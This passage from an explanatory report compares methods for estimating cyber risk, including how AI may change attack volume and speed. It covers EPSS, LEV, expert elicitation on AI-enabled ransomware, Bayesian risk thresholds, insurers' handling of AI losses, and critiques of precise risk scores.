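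1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

Mell and Spring suggest ranking flaws by EPSS or LEV, whichever is higher, and treating everything in a catalogue of exploited flaws as 100%. LEV assumes that each period brings a new 5% chance of attack. If the 5% instead reflects doubt about whether the flaw is usable at all, a year without attacks should lower the estimate rather than raise it. Mell and Spring say that LEV's margin of error is unknown because the data needed to test it are not public.

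### What changes when exploits arrive sooner

When attackers exploit flaws faster, systems are exposed for longer before they are patched, and how much longer depends on how quickly their owners patch. The median organisation in Verizon's latest data took 43 days to patch a flaw fully. If attackers need 32 days after the patch appears, as Mandiant found on average for 2021 and 2022, that organisation is exposed for 11 days. If they need five, it is exposed for 38 days. Cutting the five days to one adds only four more days of exposure. But for a company that takes a week to patch, the same cut triples the exposure, from two days to six. Further gains in attackers' speed therefore increase exposure most, in proportion, for the owners who patch fastest.

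AI can also increase the number of attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a shortage of skilled labour has been the main limit on attack volume and that AI is removing that limit. In the worked example, doubling the attempts to 40 raises the yearly chance of compromise from 10% to 18%. Doubling the success rate as well raises the chance to 33%.

The ranking tools may become less reliable too. EPSS takes account of exploit code on GitHub, but an attacker who writes an exploit with an AI model has no need to publish it. A catalogue of past attacks also helps less when the first attack comes within hours. And if exploits become so cheap that attackers use well over 5% of flaws, choosing the right flaws to fix will matter less than fixing all of them quickly.

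### Expert estimates of AI-enabled attacks

Researchers can learn little from past data about attacks that use new AI models, so they have asked experts to estimate the effect. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each risk model multiplies together the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt completes every necessary step, and the damage from a successful attack.

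In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people hold companies with 75 to 250 employees to ransom. These are the estimates without AI.

| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
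| Gaining higher privileges | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Each of six later steps | 50% to 80% | 65% to 90% | 80% to 100% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of technical success, or about 130 successful attacks a year. The low values together give about one successful attack every 12 years, and the high values about 8,500 a year. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the 90% range narrows, but its top is still roughly 100 times its bottom.

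The estimate for the number of attempts is based on little data. Murray and colleagues chose 200 after estimating that a group could manage about 150. Two other calculations gave 350 and 400, but they are not independent evidence because both assumed a success rate of about 10%. A published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 probably includes every scan or phishing email, because it works out to about 160,000 attempts per criminal.

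Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited then estimated how AI would change the inputs for this scenario. Murray and colleagues told them which hacking tasks from two benchmarks an AI model could complete. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

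Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large.

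With the best AI of October 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the fall comes from the method. The experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and removing the baseline's long upper tail lowers the average even if the middle value stays the same.

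Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Their models leave out defenders' use of AI. The AI they treat as current solved 55% of the tasks in one benchmark and 12.5% in the other. It is older than every AI model that completed one of AISI's simulated networks, so the estimates probably understate what attackers could do with AI now.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) instead uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, to estimate whether a threat has crossed a limit that should trigger action, such as pausing a model's release. The network can include defences, but it needs many estimates. A yes-or-no outcome with ten yes-or-no causes can require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, probabilities.

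### What insurers' claims and exclusions reveal

Insurers see losses across thousands of customers, so their records could be used to test such models, but not at present. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in an annual survey by the insurer Allianz, but it is not in the top 20 in claims data, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). Allianz says insurers record many AI losses as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims, and that most insurers aren't set up to track them. Michael Daum, who leads its AI claims centre, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but nobody can tell how many claims involve AI if insurers don't label them. AI losses also include some that involve no attack, such as lawsuits over exaggerated claims about AI.

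Insurance policies provide little more information. Two RAND researchers read insurers' filings with US regulators and found that some exclude AI losses but most don't specify whether they are covered (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). The analytics firm CyberCube drew a grid of six types of AI event and eleven types of policy, but left all 66 squares blank for insurers to fill in (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*). The law firm Fenwick thinks policies are becoming more explicit, as some insurers add cover for AI losses and others add broad exclusions.

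An exclusion is only weak evidence that the average loss is high. An insurer can cover frequent losses if they are predictable and unrelated, but it may refuse to cover rarer ones that could hit all its customers at once. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that AI agents could cause such losses because so many depend on a few companies' models. It also says that insurers have largely left the risk from agents out of their prices, so premiums don't indicate the size of that risk either.

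### How far to trust the numbers

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. A single company can hardly check this from its own records, because even if its true chance of compromise is 10% a year, it has a 35% chance of going ten years without one. Distinguishing a 10% annual risk from a 5% one with reasonable confidence takes about 200 company-years of records, and those records would still omit undetected compromises.

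Critics therefore object to precise-looking results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom doubted that detailed models were worthwhile with so little data. Extra detail can give "a false sense of accuracy". Most risk models also assume that their inputs are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related. Above all, nobody has been able to check models of catastrophic AI risk against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores".

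Supporters of the numbers reply that organisations make estimates anyway. A company that pays for one safeguard and rejects another has implicitly judged their value, but nobody can examine that judgement if the company never wrote it down. The security team at Swisscom, a Swiss telecoms company, found that ratings such as "red" and "high" were ambiguous and open to bias. Murray and colleagues argue that published figures let experts see exactly where they disagree. Jackson and colleagues accept part of this case, pointing out that two models can produce very different dollar losses and still rank the same defence as most helpful.

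The critics are right to object to single figures, but a vague label is no better, as the defenders point out. The robot maker can honestly put its estimate "between 1% and 57%", whereas "10%" or "medium" would hide how little it knows. It still has to check the assumptions behind that range, since the decision on the $200,000 safeguard depended on how the company treated rare, expensive losses.

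EPSS has the best published track record of these methods. It has issued dated probabilities since 2021, its developers have published tests of them, and outsiders can compare the scores with later attacks. Researchers have also tested CVSS and found that it is poor at identifying the few flaws that attackers will use. LEV has no such record yet. Companies have used FAIR for years but rarely publish their forecasts beside their actual losses, so outsiders can't judge its accuracy. Expert estimates have a long history in nuclear safety, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes, but that doesn't show that experts can predict how AI will change cyber attacks. Insurers could begin to test those predictions by recording, for every cyber claim, whether the attacker used AI and whether the target was an AI system.
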